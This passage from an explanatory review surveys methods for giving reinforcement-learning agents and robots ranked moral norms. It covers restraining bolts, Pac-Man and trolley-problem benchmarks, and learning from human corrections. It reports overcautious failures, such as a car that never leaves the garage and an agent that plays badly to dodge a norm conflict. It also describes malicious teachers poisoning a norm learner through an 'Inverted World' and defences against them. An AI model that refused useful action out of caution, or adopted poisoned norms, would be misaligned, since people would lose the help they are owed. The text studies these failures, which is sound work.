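The ranking favours the first route because it is on time and disturbs the families only once. The smallest penalties that make the robot choose it are just above 2 for lateness and just above 4 for cutting through the room. The norm against lateness is more important but gets the smaller penalty, because the robot gains a lot from cutting through the room on the way back.

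The same thing happened in one of the experiments. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan returned to the merchant who collects wood and ore, and ranked reaching the market before sunset above staying out of dangerous areas. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The only way to the market led through one such area. The merchant crossed it, then avoided another, even though the route through that one offered more to collect. When the ban on dangerous areas was the only norm, the merchant had circled near its home until time ran out.

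They also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation, which required the merchant to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it in a dangerous area. The program made the merchant keep moving towards the market, so it couldn't avoid the first dangerous area by staying at home. It handed over its goods there and avoided the second area. The penalty was 67.7 for keeping the goods and 2.9 for entering the area, which suggests that the merchant gave up a lot of reward by obeying the duty.

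### What the guarantee requires

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan prove that any policy that is optimal under the calculated penalties follows the ranking. Without a ranking, they can guarantee the fewest possible violations of every norm only if the norms never conflict, meaning that every state offers at least one action that is best for all the norms at once. The ranking removes this condition but requires designers to put every norm above or below every other, although the method can be extended to some rankings that leave pairs of norms unordered.

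The proof is about optimal policies, so it doesn't cover an agent that stopped learning too early. It also discounts future violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts as 0.35, so two of them count as 0.70. A robot that had to choose between disturbing one family now and two families ten steps later would disturb the two families later, and the guarantee would still hold.

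Convex hull value iteration also takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, it has to keep every possible policy, meaning every way to assign an action to each state. With four actions, that is about a million policies for 10 states and about a trillion for 20. Most environments are far from the worst case, but calculating the merchant's two penalties still took about two and a half hours on a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. As a form of value iteration, the method also normally requires the probability that each action leads to each state. The hospital robot can learn without these probabilities, but its designers would need them to use the method.

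### Ranking values instead of norms

The calculation builds on work by Rodriguez-Soto and others, who rank moral values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose three values are safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own task). The paper reports that the car learns to behave differently when these values are ranked differently.

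Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) detail an earlier version in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. Their car earns a reward of 14 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step. It also loses 10 on the relevant value for hitting a pedestrian or driving over a bumpy patch. Designers must not rank achievement first, because the end shouldn't justify the means. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan are stricter and always put the task last.

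When safety ranked first, comfort second and achievement third, the car avoided all pedestrians and bumps and earned 6 for its task. A car that pursued only its task would have earned 10 for it but lost 27.5 on safety and comfort. If the calculated weights follow the order in which the paper defines the three rewards, they were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Hitting a pedestrian would then subtract 5.5 from the car's reward and driving over a bump would subtract 7.5, even though safety ranks above comfort.

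The 2023 paper also proves that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, every strict ranking has a set of weights that enforces it. These weights may be hard to find, so the result is compatible with *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which argues that there is generally no straightforward way to express such a ranking in a single reward function. The 2022 paper instead presents algorithms that learn from several reward functions directly, and proves that they converge. The algorithms maximise the first reward function, then the second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on.

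Finding the weights takes much longer as the number of values grows. In a test environment with seven positions along each dimension and one dimension per value, the average calculation took 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly 5 hours for seven. Part of the increase occurs because each added value multiplies the number of states in the environment by seven. Almost all the time is spent finding the candidate policies, so if people change the ranking, the program can redo the remaining steps in a fraction of a second.

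A norm in a restraining bolt can only produce penalties, whereas a value may also produce rewards for praiseworthy actions. Those rewards could give an agent a reason to linger and collect them, as rewards for compliance would. The car's safety and comfort rewards avoid this because they are never positive.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Strictly ranking norms can lead to bad decisions when actions have uncertain results. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. The probability of a collision is zero in the garage but always above zero on the road, however carefully the car drives. Nothing lower in the ranking can outweigh this difference, so the car stays in the garage.

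In such cases, penalties must be extreme to enforce the ranking. If a trip is worth 1 and carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision, the penalty for a collision must be over a million to keep the car at home, and if the risk is one in a billion, it must be over a billion. The proof that suitable weights exist is still correct, but nobody would want the resulting car, because it would stay at home to avoid even these tiny risks.

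A defender of strict rankings could reply that the designers wrote down the wrong norm, because people demand that drivers take reasonable care, not that they eliminate all risk of a collision. If the top norm required a collision risk below one in a million per trip, the car could leave the garage. But unless a lower-ranked norm required it to reduce the risk further, the car would treat all risks below the limit as equal and drive faster to save time until it reached the limit. The reply also works only for norms where people can say how much risk is acceptable.

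A fixed order also assumes that priorities never vary with the situation, which is a separate objection.

### A weaker ranking

Neufeld and colleagues keep the ranking but let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one. They score each trained agent by a formula. For two norms, it is

score = reward / highest possible reward + b × c₁ + b² × c₂

c₁ is the share of possible violations of the weaker norm that the agent avoids, and c₂ is the same share for the stronger norm. When the parameter b is 1, its minimum, both norms and the reward count equally. When b is very large, the stronger norm decides almost every comparison, as in a strict ranking. Norms can also share a rank.

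Suppose two agents earn the same reward but differ in how well they follow the norms:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations avoided, stronger norm | 95% | 93% |
| Share of violations avoided, weaker norm | 80% | 95% |
| Score without the reward, b = 5 | 27.75 | 28.00 |
| Score without the reward, b = 10 | 103.0 | 102.5 |

Suppose one percentage point on the stronger norm is worth b points on the weaker one. Agent B scores 2 points lower than agent A on the stronger norm and 15 points higher on the weaker one, so it is better overall if b is below 7.5. If the stronger norm always took priority, agent A would be better however small its advantage on that norm.

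The parameter b doesn't enter the agent's own reward. A search program tries different penalties, trains agents with them, scores the agents by the formula and uses the results to choose which penalties to try next. The search doesn't need convex hull value iteration, so it can work in environments with far too many states for the exact calculation. When Neufeld and colleagues tried it on the merchant, it found different penalties from the exact method, but they led to the same behaviour.

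In the Pac-Man experiments, b was 10, which would be far too low for the car. If there is one norm, against collisions, and a trip earns the highest possible reward, the car gains 1 by driving and loses 10 times the probability of a collision, so it would leave the garage whenever the risk was below 10%. To make it stay in the garage at risks above one in a million, b would have to be a million, or the designers would have to put the norm several ranks above the task. The formula therefore solves the garage problem only if someone can say how much risk a trip is worth.

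The exchange rate also depends on how many violations are possible. In a maze with twice as many ghosts, eating one would be half as large a share of the possible violations, so it would count half as much against the agent, even if nobody's view of eating ghosts had changed. Designers who wanted b to reflect a community's norms would have to ask people how many breaches of the weaker norm are as bad as one breach of the stronger norm. They couldn't get this number from Malle's scale of norm words.

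### Pac-Man under one norm

Neufeld and colleagues tested two learning algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate Q-values with a neural network, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The agents could observe 83 features of the game and the state of each norm's automaton, which indicated, for example, whether they still had to eat a ghost. The figures below are averages over 20 separately trained agents that each played 10,000 games.

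| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which the agent broke the duty to eat a ghost | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 64.7% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 72.7% | 1,498 |
| Ban | DQN | 0.009 | – | 869 |
| Ban | PPO | 0.005 | – | 839 |
| Duty to eat a ghost | DQN | – | 12.1% | 1,438 |
| Duty to eat a ghost | PPO | – | 5.6% | 1,441 |
| Ban and stronger duty | DQN | 0.09 | 40.6% | 44 |
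| Ban and stronger duty | PPO | 1.03 | 3.6% | 909 |
| Ban, stronger duty, and stopping afterwards | DQN | 0.86 | 11.9% | 856 |
| Ban, stronger duty, and stopping afterwards | PPO | 1.10 | 3.3% | 1,030 |

The ban worked almost perfectly. Lost ghost points account for the whole drop in score from 1,490 to 869, since each ghost is worth 200 points and the DQN agent without norms earned about 742 points from them. Excluding ghosts, the agent under the ban scored higher, with 867 points compared with 748. It also won more often, in 93% of games instead of 84%, perhaps because chasing ghosts is risky.

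Two rival methods for deep reinforcement learning broke the ban 0.06 and 0.19 times per game. Unlike the bolt, they need an abstract model of the game, but they need less training. When blue ghosts were allowed, the two methods led to about as few violations as the bolt.

The DQN agent made more use of the exception for blue ghosts than the PPO agent did. It ate 1.90 blue ghosts and 0.05 orange ones per game, while the PPO agent ate 0.73 blue and 0.02 orange. The PPO agent also scored lower, with 963 points to the DQN agent's 1,214. Neufeld and colleagues think that PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart. The PPO agent broke no norm by leaving blue ghosts alone, because it was permitted but not required to eat them. But a robot that makes too little use of its permissions can still be a nuisance, for example if it stays silent when a patient has said it may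 talk.

### Pac-Man under conflicting norms

When the ban conflicted with the stronger duty, the best an agent could do was eat exactly one ghost, early in the game. The PPO agent came close, breaking the duty in about 4% of games and eating more than one ghost in 5.6%.

The DQN agent broke the stronger duty in about 41% of games and ate a ghost in fewer than 10%. In at least half of its games it did neither, which is possible only if its score never reached 100 in those games. It won 18% of all games and averaged 44 points, so it apparently often satisfied both norms by playing so badly that the conflict between them never arose.

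This result doesn't prove that DQN is unsuited to conflicts, because Neufeld and colleagues reused penalties for DQN that the search had chosen by training PPO agents. With the extra rule about stopping, which came with a different set of penalties, DQN broke the duty in only 12% of games. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties and how much from the extra rule.

Adding the exception for blue ghosts should have removed the conflict, because an agent could satisfy both norms by eating a blue ghost, but the agents only partly managed this. DQN broke the duty in 17% of games and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game, while PPO broke it in 5% and ate 0.40. A different set of penalties lowered DQN's figures to 8% and 0.05, so the search had missed a clearly better solution, possibly because it evaluated each set of penalties using only five trained agents.

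Neufeld and colleagues used the same three rules to test the effect of b. Raising b slightly improved compliance with the duty to eat a ghost but greatly increased the number of orange ghosts eaten. A strict ranking would always require this trade, so the result supports their argument for a weaker ranking.

Both algorithms almost always obeyed the contrary-to-duty obligation to stop after eating a ghost. DQN never violated it, and PPO violated it 0.0032 times per game. Neufeld and colleagues describe PPO's rate as 0.08% of all possible violations, which counts all four ghosts an agent could eat. PPO failed to stop after about 0.3% of the ghosts it did eat. But stopping for one turn reduces the score by only one point, and the search considered no penalty below 50. The merchant that had to hand over its goods was a harder test of whether an agent will make amends when doing so means a large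 loss.

### What the training required

Neufeld and colleagues first ran 12 trials for each set of norms to find out how much training the agents needed. The ban alone took 2.5 million steps, and the exception for blue ghosts took 5 to 10 million. For the duty to eat a ghost, PPO needed 10 million steps and DQN 20 million. The conflicting norms took up to 20 million.

They then tried 100 sets of penalties for each set of norms, with values between 50 and 5,000. For the ban, the search produced a penalty of 1,637. Each trial trained five agents. If each agent trains for 20 million steps, which takes about five hours on one processor core, a search needs about 2,500 hours of computing, or more than three months on a single core. Many cores can share the work. Neufeld and colleagues expect larger sets of norms to need only modestly more trials, but they have so far tested at most three rules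 at once.

Agents that saw only images of the game, together with the states of the automata, also learned the ban, eating 0.0009 ghosts per game. They found the exception harder to learn because frightened ghosts turn a very pale orange or blue. Training failed on the conflicting norms. The penalty for not eating a ghost arrives only when the score reaches 100, long after the agent passed up its chances, and these agents couldn't connect the two. Even in these tests, the bolt received word of each eaten ghost directly from the program. A robot that had to recognise violations from its own camera would sometimes be penalised by mistake and sometimes not be penalised when it should be.

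### MoralityGym

Pac-Man's norms are easy to count, but few people have strong feelings about them. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 scenarios based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The agent moves around a grid and has to reach a goal while a trolley heads for people, animals or robots on the track. The agent can pull levers to divert the trolley or push someone into its path.

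Each norm has a force, as in the definition by Malle and colleagues. But here force is a whole number that no two norms may share, and only the order matters. A norm with force 2 outranks one with force 1 by exactly as much as if its force were 100. Rosen and colleagues call the ranked list a morality chain. They give the lowest norm a weight of 1 and calculate the others from the bottom up:

weight = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

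β is the smallest difference in compliance that should matter, such as 0.01. With two norms, the weights are then 200 and 1, and a third norm at the top would have a weight of 20,200. An agent's overall score is the weighted average of how well it follows each norm, from 0 to 1.

In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever diverts it to a track with three people, and pushing a bystander onto the track stops it at the price of one life. One norm forbids harming anyone by pushing them, and the other asks the agent to minimise deaths. The weights above give these scores:

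| Action | Deaths | Score if not pushing ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

If the norm against pushing ranks first, an agent that lets five people die scores 0.995, and saving two of them adds only 0.002. These scores put the actions in the right order for that ranking, but a score close to 1 is very weak evidence of how the agent handled the lower-ranked norm.

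Rosen and colleagues tested five agents under four rankings. Two rankings focused on minimising harm, first to people, then to animals, then to robots. The other two put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of minimising harm. One ranking of each kind also included a norm against letting the agent itself come to harm. The results cover 14 combinations of ranking and scenario:

| Agent | What it learned from | Range of scores | Combinations in which it beat the random agent |
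|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with shaped reward | Task reward minus a moral penalty | 0.786–0.996 | 14 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Task reward, with a limit on the moral penalty | 0.470–0.906 | 12 |
| PPO | Task reward only | 0.019–0.520 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Task reward, with a limit on the moral penalty | 0.019–0.764 | 1 |
| Random | Nothing | 0.051–0.955 | – |

Subtracting a moral penalty from the reward worked best in all 14 combinations. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method for keeping agents safe, did worse than random behaviour in 13 of them. An agent that heads efficiently for its goal may leave the trolley to kill five people, while a random agent sometimes happens to pull the lever. The random agent scored 0.955 in a scenario where the top norm forbade pushing, perhaps because it seldom managed to push anyone.

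The two most successful agents protected people and animals but often let themselves be destroyed, as the ranking of norms required. The agent trained only on its task preserved itself but failed to protect people.

The shaped reward had an advantage because its penalty used the same weights as the final score, but the constrained agents also trained with these weights, so this doesn't explain why they did worse. None of the five agents used a lexicographic algorithm or an ordered restraining bolt, so the experiment doesn't show how well methods designed for ranked norms would do.

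Unlike the restraining bolt, the moral penalty doesn't count repeated violations of such a norm. An agent that breaks the norm against pushing receives only one penalty for it per game, however many people it pushes. A separate norm still counts the people harmed, but the norm against pushing gives the agent no reason to stop after the first push.

Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can't represent dilemmas in which two norms are equally strong. For example, if two patients in equal pain call the hospital robot at the same moment, its duties to them are equally strong, but a morality chain would have to put one patient above the other in advance. If norms could share a rank, as in the weaker ranking of Neufeld and colleagues, the robot could go to whichever patient it can reach sooner.

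## Correcting and extending a given set of rules

Once a robot starts using a list of norms, the people around it will find mistakes in the list, think of norms that are missing, and change their minds about others. A hybrid robot starts with a list and revises it when people correct it, so it needs much less trial and error than a robot that starts with no norms.

### The norm-learning game

Malle and colleagues design the starting norm base like a large table, with a row for every context and a column for every action. Each cell records how strongly people demand or forbid that action in that context. Most cells stay empty. Designers would fill in the others from studies like the ones with pictured scenes, and from nursing training materials, hospital manuals and interviews.

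The robot then plays a norm-learning game. It receives a task and proposes a plan, and people from the hospital tell it what is wrong with the plan. The game takes place in text at first and later in virtual reality, so the robot's mistakes can't hurt anyone. The game is especially useful for teaching prohibitions, because the robot would seldom see anyone break them.

Suppose the supervising nurse asks the robot to take painkillers to Ms. Jones. It plans to collect them from the medicine cabinet, walk in through her open door, announce itself and hand them over. This plan could contain all three kinds of error that Malle and colleagues expect:

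| Error | Problem with the plan | Correction | What the robot changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | It assumes that Ms. Jones is alone | "A doctor is examining her" | It switches to the norms for a room with a doctor in it, and waits outside |
| Missing norm | It takes the painkillers without asking | "You need the chief physician's permission" | It adds a norm for collecting pain medication |
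| Wrong force | It walks in before announcing itself | "Announcing yourself is more important" | It ranks announcing itself above going in |

The last correction is the hardest to apply. If going in has a force of 0.5 and announcing has 0.4, the robot could raise announcing to 0.6 or lower going in to 0.3. Both changes make announcing more important than going in, as the teacher asked, but only the first puts it above a third norm with a force of 0.5. A graded word from the teacher, such as "expected", would narrow the choice. Malle and colleagues also point out that "more important" often means "do this first". The robot should both announce itself and go in, but it can't work out the order from two numbers, so Malle and colleagues suggest writing such norms in temporal logic.

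The 2020 paper that proposed this system didn't test it as a whole. Related work has since tested whether a robot can learn from the mix of feedback people give.

### Instruction and evaluation

A teacher can tell a robot what to do ("announce yourself") or judge what it has just done ("that was rude"). In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), people who taught norms to a simulated robot naturally did both, shifting between them depending on how expert the robot seemed and how its learning was progressing. A robot that could use only one kind of feedback would miss much of what they taught.

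Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, explain how one algorithm can use both. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the robot has a weight for each feature of a situation, and it chooses actions with higher Q-values more often. Each piece of feedback shifts the weights to make some action a more or less likely:

change in w = α × f × (slope of log P(a | s) with respect to w)

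For an instruction, a is the action the teacher named and f is 1. For an evaluation, a is the action the robot took and f is the teacher's score, which can be negative.

Suppose the learning rate α is 1 and the robot's weight for announcing itself is 0, so it is equally likely to announce itself or enter silently. The instruction "announce yourself" raises the weight to 0.5 and the probability of announcing to 62%. From the same starting point, a score of −2 for a silent entry raises the weight to 1 and the probability to 73%. Criticism works well here because there is only one alternative to silence. If the robot had ten possible actions, criticism of one would leave nine others to choose from, whereas an instruction would specify which to take.

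Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 50 squares with five colours, where the robot had to reach a goal without entering squares of a prohibited colour. Their teachers were programs. The results depended on how the teachers judged the robot:

- Some teachers scored the long-term prospects of the robot's current policy. Robots that valued the future highly then reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted ones broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal.
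- Other teachers scored only the latest action, as if the robot would behave perfectly from then on. Far-sighted robots then reached the goal with few violations.
- When teachers combined this second kind of scoring with instructions, more instruction tended to reduce violations and more evaluation tended to increase success. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation was the best compromise, though the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

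These teachers chose between instruction and evaluation at random. Hsiung and colleagues think human teachers might do better because they choose for a reason, but the simulations can't show this.

The 2022 study of norm teaching also found that the robot learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of guiding it through each one. A nurse who can say "stay out of the waiting room" doesn't have to correct the robot on every square of the floor.

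### Learning rules about ownership

A reward function doesn't give people a rule they can read and edit. The robot in *That’s Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) revises explicit rules such as "forbid throwing away an object if anyone owns it". It may do anything the rules don't forbid.

Suppose the hospital robot is about to throw away a mug, and a nurse says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The nurse has told it that the mug belongs to Casey, that it mustn't throw the mug away, and that the ownership is the reason. Other corrections contain only one of these pieces of information, so the robot needs several ways to revise its rules:

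- If someone forbids an action that no rule covers, it looks for a new rule that covers this case and as few permitted cases as possible.
- If someone permits an action that a rule forbids, it cuts an exception out of the rule, keeping as many of the known prohibitions as it can.
- If someone states a new prohibition, it narrows the prohibition to fit the cases it knows are permitted, and then adds it.
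- If someone states a general permission, it narrows this to fit the known prohibitions, and then subtracts it from the existing rules.

The robot interprets what people say more narrowly than the literal words, but never more broadly. Tan and colleagues argue that this matches how people talk. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it", but almost never means "Don't touch anyone's stuff!"

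Some corrections could be about either a rule or a fact. If a robot's only rule protects owned objects and someone stops it from throwing away an old newspaper, the newspaper may belong to somebody, or there may be a separate rule about newspapers. Tan and colleagues' robot looks for a new rule if more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions it has received conflict with its current rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and concludes that the newspaper probably has an owner.

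They tested the learning in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks, 15 of which belonged to three people. Three norms restricted which blocks the robot could throw away, pick up or collect. The table shows how often the learned rules gave the right answer:

| Share of blocks the teacher had ruled on | Owners known | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

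(The description of the experiment gives the middle share as 75%, but the results give it as half.) Assuming that everything is allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time. When the robot had little information, its rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even though they predicted most cases correctly. Such rules could easily fail in another room, but a person could read and replace them, which is harder with a set of weights.

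In a further test, the robot learned while it worked through all 20 blocks. It averaged 6.3 mistakes when throwing blocks away, compared with 15 for a robot without norms. It also averaged 6.3 when collecting blocks, compared with 8.75 for the robot without norms. The benefit was therefore much smaller where fewer actions were forbidden.

### Keeping track of the evidence

Tan and colleagues' robot can represent uncertainty about who owns a mug, but it does not record how many people support each of its rules. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that does. The program extracts a behaviour, a context and a verdict (obligatory, optional or impermissible) from sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus". It separately stores how common the behaviour is, based on sentences such as "People rarely eat on the bus". It can therefore learn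 both that stealing is forbidden and that people sometimes steal.

The program gives each statement a weight of 0.9 and leaves the other 0.1 uncommitted, because it never trusts a source completely. It combines statements by Dempster's rule, which multiplies the weights, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. If one person says eating on the bus is optional and another says it is forbidden, the calculation is:

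| Conclusion | Weight before rescaling | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Forbidden | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Uncommitted | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.05 |

The program adopts a verdict only when support for it, including half of the uncommitted weight, reaches 0.9, so here it adopts neither. In Olson and Forbus's own example, a bus driver and a sign indicate that eating is optional, two friends say it is forbidden, and a stranger says people should eat. Optional and forbidden tie again, at just under 0.48 each.

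Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that stated norms and 135 that didn't. It recognised all 100 and misread four of the others as norms. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. These tests show that the program can read and store simple statements, which was their only purpose.

The program can revise a norm after one or two sentences, but it doesn't generalise from one behaviour or context to another. A nurse who forbids eating in the medicine room would have to forbid drinking there separately. Tan and colleagues' robot does generalise, but it may learn the wrong rule.

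### Switching norms on and off

A correction changes behaviour only if the robot's decisions depend on the corrected norm. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan make this easy for norms the agent has already learned, because their ordered restraining bolt has a separate value function for each norm. The agent chooses the action with the highest total:

expected task reward − sum of (penalty × switch × expected violations)

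Each norm has its own switch, which is 1 when the norm is in force and 0 when it isn't. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for cutting through the families' waiting room and 8 for taking the corridor, but the shortcut breaks one norm with a penalty of 5. When the norm is on, the shortcut is worth only 5, so the robot takes the corridor. If the hospital lifts the norm for the night, the shortcut is worth 10 and the robot takes it without further training.

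In one demonstration, a norm forbade a merchant agent to take wood, but after 15 time steps a new permission allowed it to take some if it had none. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again. Designers may have to recalculate the penalties when they switch norms, but they can skip the slowest part.

Even when a familiar norm is switched off, the robot may miss a plan that is worthwhile only if it ignores the norm for several steps in a row. This is because the estimates describe what will happen if the robot returns to its old policy after the next action.

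An agent has no learned value function for a new norm. If the hospital bans robots from the staff lift at mealtimes, the robot must train with the new norm before it has an estimate of which routes will end in a violation, and only then can it multiply that estimate by a penalty. A norm that refers to earlier events also adds states that the robot has never learned about. In terms of the norm-learning game, correcting a wrong force may only require a new penalty, whereas adding a missing norm requires more learning.

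A program that checks explicit rules before it acts can obey a new norm at once. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a dialogue program, SocialBot, that shares information about someone only if it can prove that this person would permit it. If the person forbids sharing, SocialBot applies the ban from the next question. But the check only blocks a plan, so a robot that discovered at the lift door that it wasn't allowed to use the lift would still need to find another route.

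### How people learn a new rule

People can also learn a moral rule, even an arbitrary one, from corrections alone. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) gave 130 people a scenario in which kidnappers were holding two groups hostage and the participant could save only one. Each group appeared as the face of a die, with small human figures inside the dots. Both groups had the same number of people, but one die had fewer dots with more people in each.

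Some participants heard "correct" whenever they saved the group with fewer dots, and others whenever they saved the group with more dots. A third set received no feedback. After 30 choices, everyone made 20 more without feedback. Participants who had received feedback learned their rule well and kept using it. Those rewarded for saving the group with fewer dots did so 94% of the time during learning and 97% afterwards.

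A second experiment, with 240 new participants, changed the last 20 choices so that one group was larger. When the die with fewer dots held more people, participants chose to save the larger group at these rates:

| What participants had learned | Saved the larger group |
|---|---|
| Choose fewer dots | 96% |
| No feedback | 89% |
| Choose more dots | 66% |

*Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* interprets this as flexibility, because most people abandoned a learned rule when it would have saved fewer lives. But the rule still had a strong effect, lowering the rate from 89% to 66%. Answers in that group varied so widely that some people probably followed the rule almost every time while others dropped it.

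The experiments suggest that people don't let feedback on one rule replace everything else they value, but the evidence that people revised the rule is weaker. The groups were always equal in size during learning, so participants may have learned "when the numbers are equal, choose more dots", which doesn't conflict with saving the larger group. They may also have treated the task as a puzzle about what the experimenters wanted, since nobody gave them a reason to think that dots matter morally. A robot trained on the same feedback would have no reason to save the larger group unless its norm base already contained a norm about saving lives. This is a reason to start with some norms instead of relying on corrections alone.

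### Teachers who contradict each other

Olson and Forbus's program handles a tie well, but it gives the majority too much support when a large group is almost evenly divided. Suppose 101 nurses say that robots must not enter the linen room and 100 say that entering is optional. Under Dempster's rule with these weights, 100 statements on each side cancel out, and the one left over gives the prohibition a support of 0.91. The program would therefore adopt the prohibition, although almost half the nurses disagree. The calculation treats disagreement as noise about a single correct answer, but these nurses really do disagree, and their community may have no norm on the matter.

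The program also ignores the order of the statements. If 30 people have told it that phone calls are forbidden and the hospital then permits them, it needs 31 statements in favour before it adopts the new norm. SocialBot takes order into account, but only for one person's changing wishes. It can't weigh several people's wishes against each other.

A robot could instead look for inconsistencies in its teachers' feedback and point them out, as Malle and colleagues propose. This might prompt the teachers to discuss contradictions in their own norms. Hsiung and colleagues also suggest asking people to resolve such disagreements. Asking seems right for the linen room, where the robot can wait for an answer, but it won't help a robot that has to act immediately.

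### Teachers who mean harm

A robot that accepts whatever most people tell it can be misled by people who lie. Olson and Forbus's program gives every statement the same weight, so a visitor who repeated an instruction three times would outweigh two nurses who each contradicted it once.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) gave their program five principles that no teacher can change. Four prohibit harm, unfairness, restricting someone's freedom and restricting access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others. The program combines these with its factual knowledge. From the fact that kicking a dog harms the dog, for example, it infers that kicking dogs is forbidden, no matter how many people say otherwise.

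They trained the program on an "Inverted World" in which every norm was reversed, so that hitting people was obligatory. The test covered 34 moral norms and 75 conventions, such as how to eat soup:

| | Moral norms judged correctly | Inverted conventions learned |
|---|---|---|
| Without the principles | 0 of 34 | 75 of 75 |
| With the principles | 28 of 34 | 74 of 75 |

The program resisted all 27 reversals that would have permitted something a principle forbids, but only one of the seven that concerned a duty to help. This is because a ban on all harm implies a ban on every kind of harm, but a duty to help doesn't imply a duty to share, since there are other ways to help. The one convention it failed to learn was that people should talk back to their teachers, because it had linked talking back to harm.

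The protection therefore depends on the program's facts as well as its principles. A malicious teacher who couldn't teach it that harm is acceptable might still teach it that something harmful is harmless. The principles can also block honest corrections. Olson and Forbus give the example of a surgeon, who has to cut a patient to cure them. They think the resulting contradiction is useful because it identifies a dilemma. In a hospital, though, someone would still need a way to tell the program that surgery is allowed.

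### Corrections that spread too far

An honest correction can also change the robot's behaviour in cases the teacher wasn't thinking of. Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the weights of features, so criticism for entering one red square lowers the value of every red square. This is what the teacher wants if red marks a prohibited room. But if a nurse criticises the hospital robot for entering during an examination, and the robot's only relevant feature is "patient's room", it will become less likely to enter any patient's room, including those where patients are waiting for their medication.

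With explicit rules, the scope of a correction depends on how the program treats earlier exceptions. Suppose Ms. Jones tells the robot that it may discuss her test results with her daughter, and a week later says, "Don't discuss my health with anyone." SocialBot's rules would apply the new ban to the daughter, because a later, broader prohibition cancels an earlier permission. If Ms. Jones had given the instructions in the opposite order, the daughter would have been an exception. In the first case, Tan and colleagues' method would instead narrow the new ban to fit the conversations already known to be permitted, so the robot might go on talking to the daughter after Ms. Jones had told it to stop. If narrowing the ban didn't remove enough of the conflicts, the method wouldn't add it at all.

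Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 artificial dialogues that covered every combination of conflicting instructions in their design, and it answered as intended every time. The dialogues concerned only who may learn about someone's likes and dislikes. SocialBot's caution suits private information, because the robot can still tell the daughter later but can't take back what it has said. The same caution would be dangerous if Ms. Jones had told the robot to fetch a nurse whenever she fell and later, wanting to sleep, told it not to bring anyone into her room, because the robot would then leave her on the floor after a fall.

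## Whether maximising a moral reward counts as following a norm

A hospital robot that always announces itself complies with the norm, whether it does so because patients and staff demand it or only because it earns a reward. But moral philosophers often want more than compliance. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly to the situation, unlike someone who gives the same amount to look good.

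There are four objections to the idea that an agent can follow moral norms by maximising a reward. Two are about what a reward can represent, and two are about the agent's reasons for acting.

### Rewards come in degrees, but rightness does not

"Good" and "bad" come in degrees, and an action can also be neutral. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, "right" and "wrong" work differently, because every action is one or the other. Their argument runs as follows:

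1. A reward comes in degrees.
2. Rightness does not come in degrees.
3. Something that comes in degrees can't stand for something that doesn't.
4. Therefore, a reward can't stand for rightness.

The argument seems sound, but there is another way to define rightness for a reinforcement learner. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves suggest calling an action right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most moral reward. An action either belongs to that policy or doesn't, even though rewards come in degrees, just as a jury weighs stronger and weaker evidence but returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty. The reward can then represent how strongly something counts for or against an action, much as "frowned upon" and "forbidden" express different strengths of demand.

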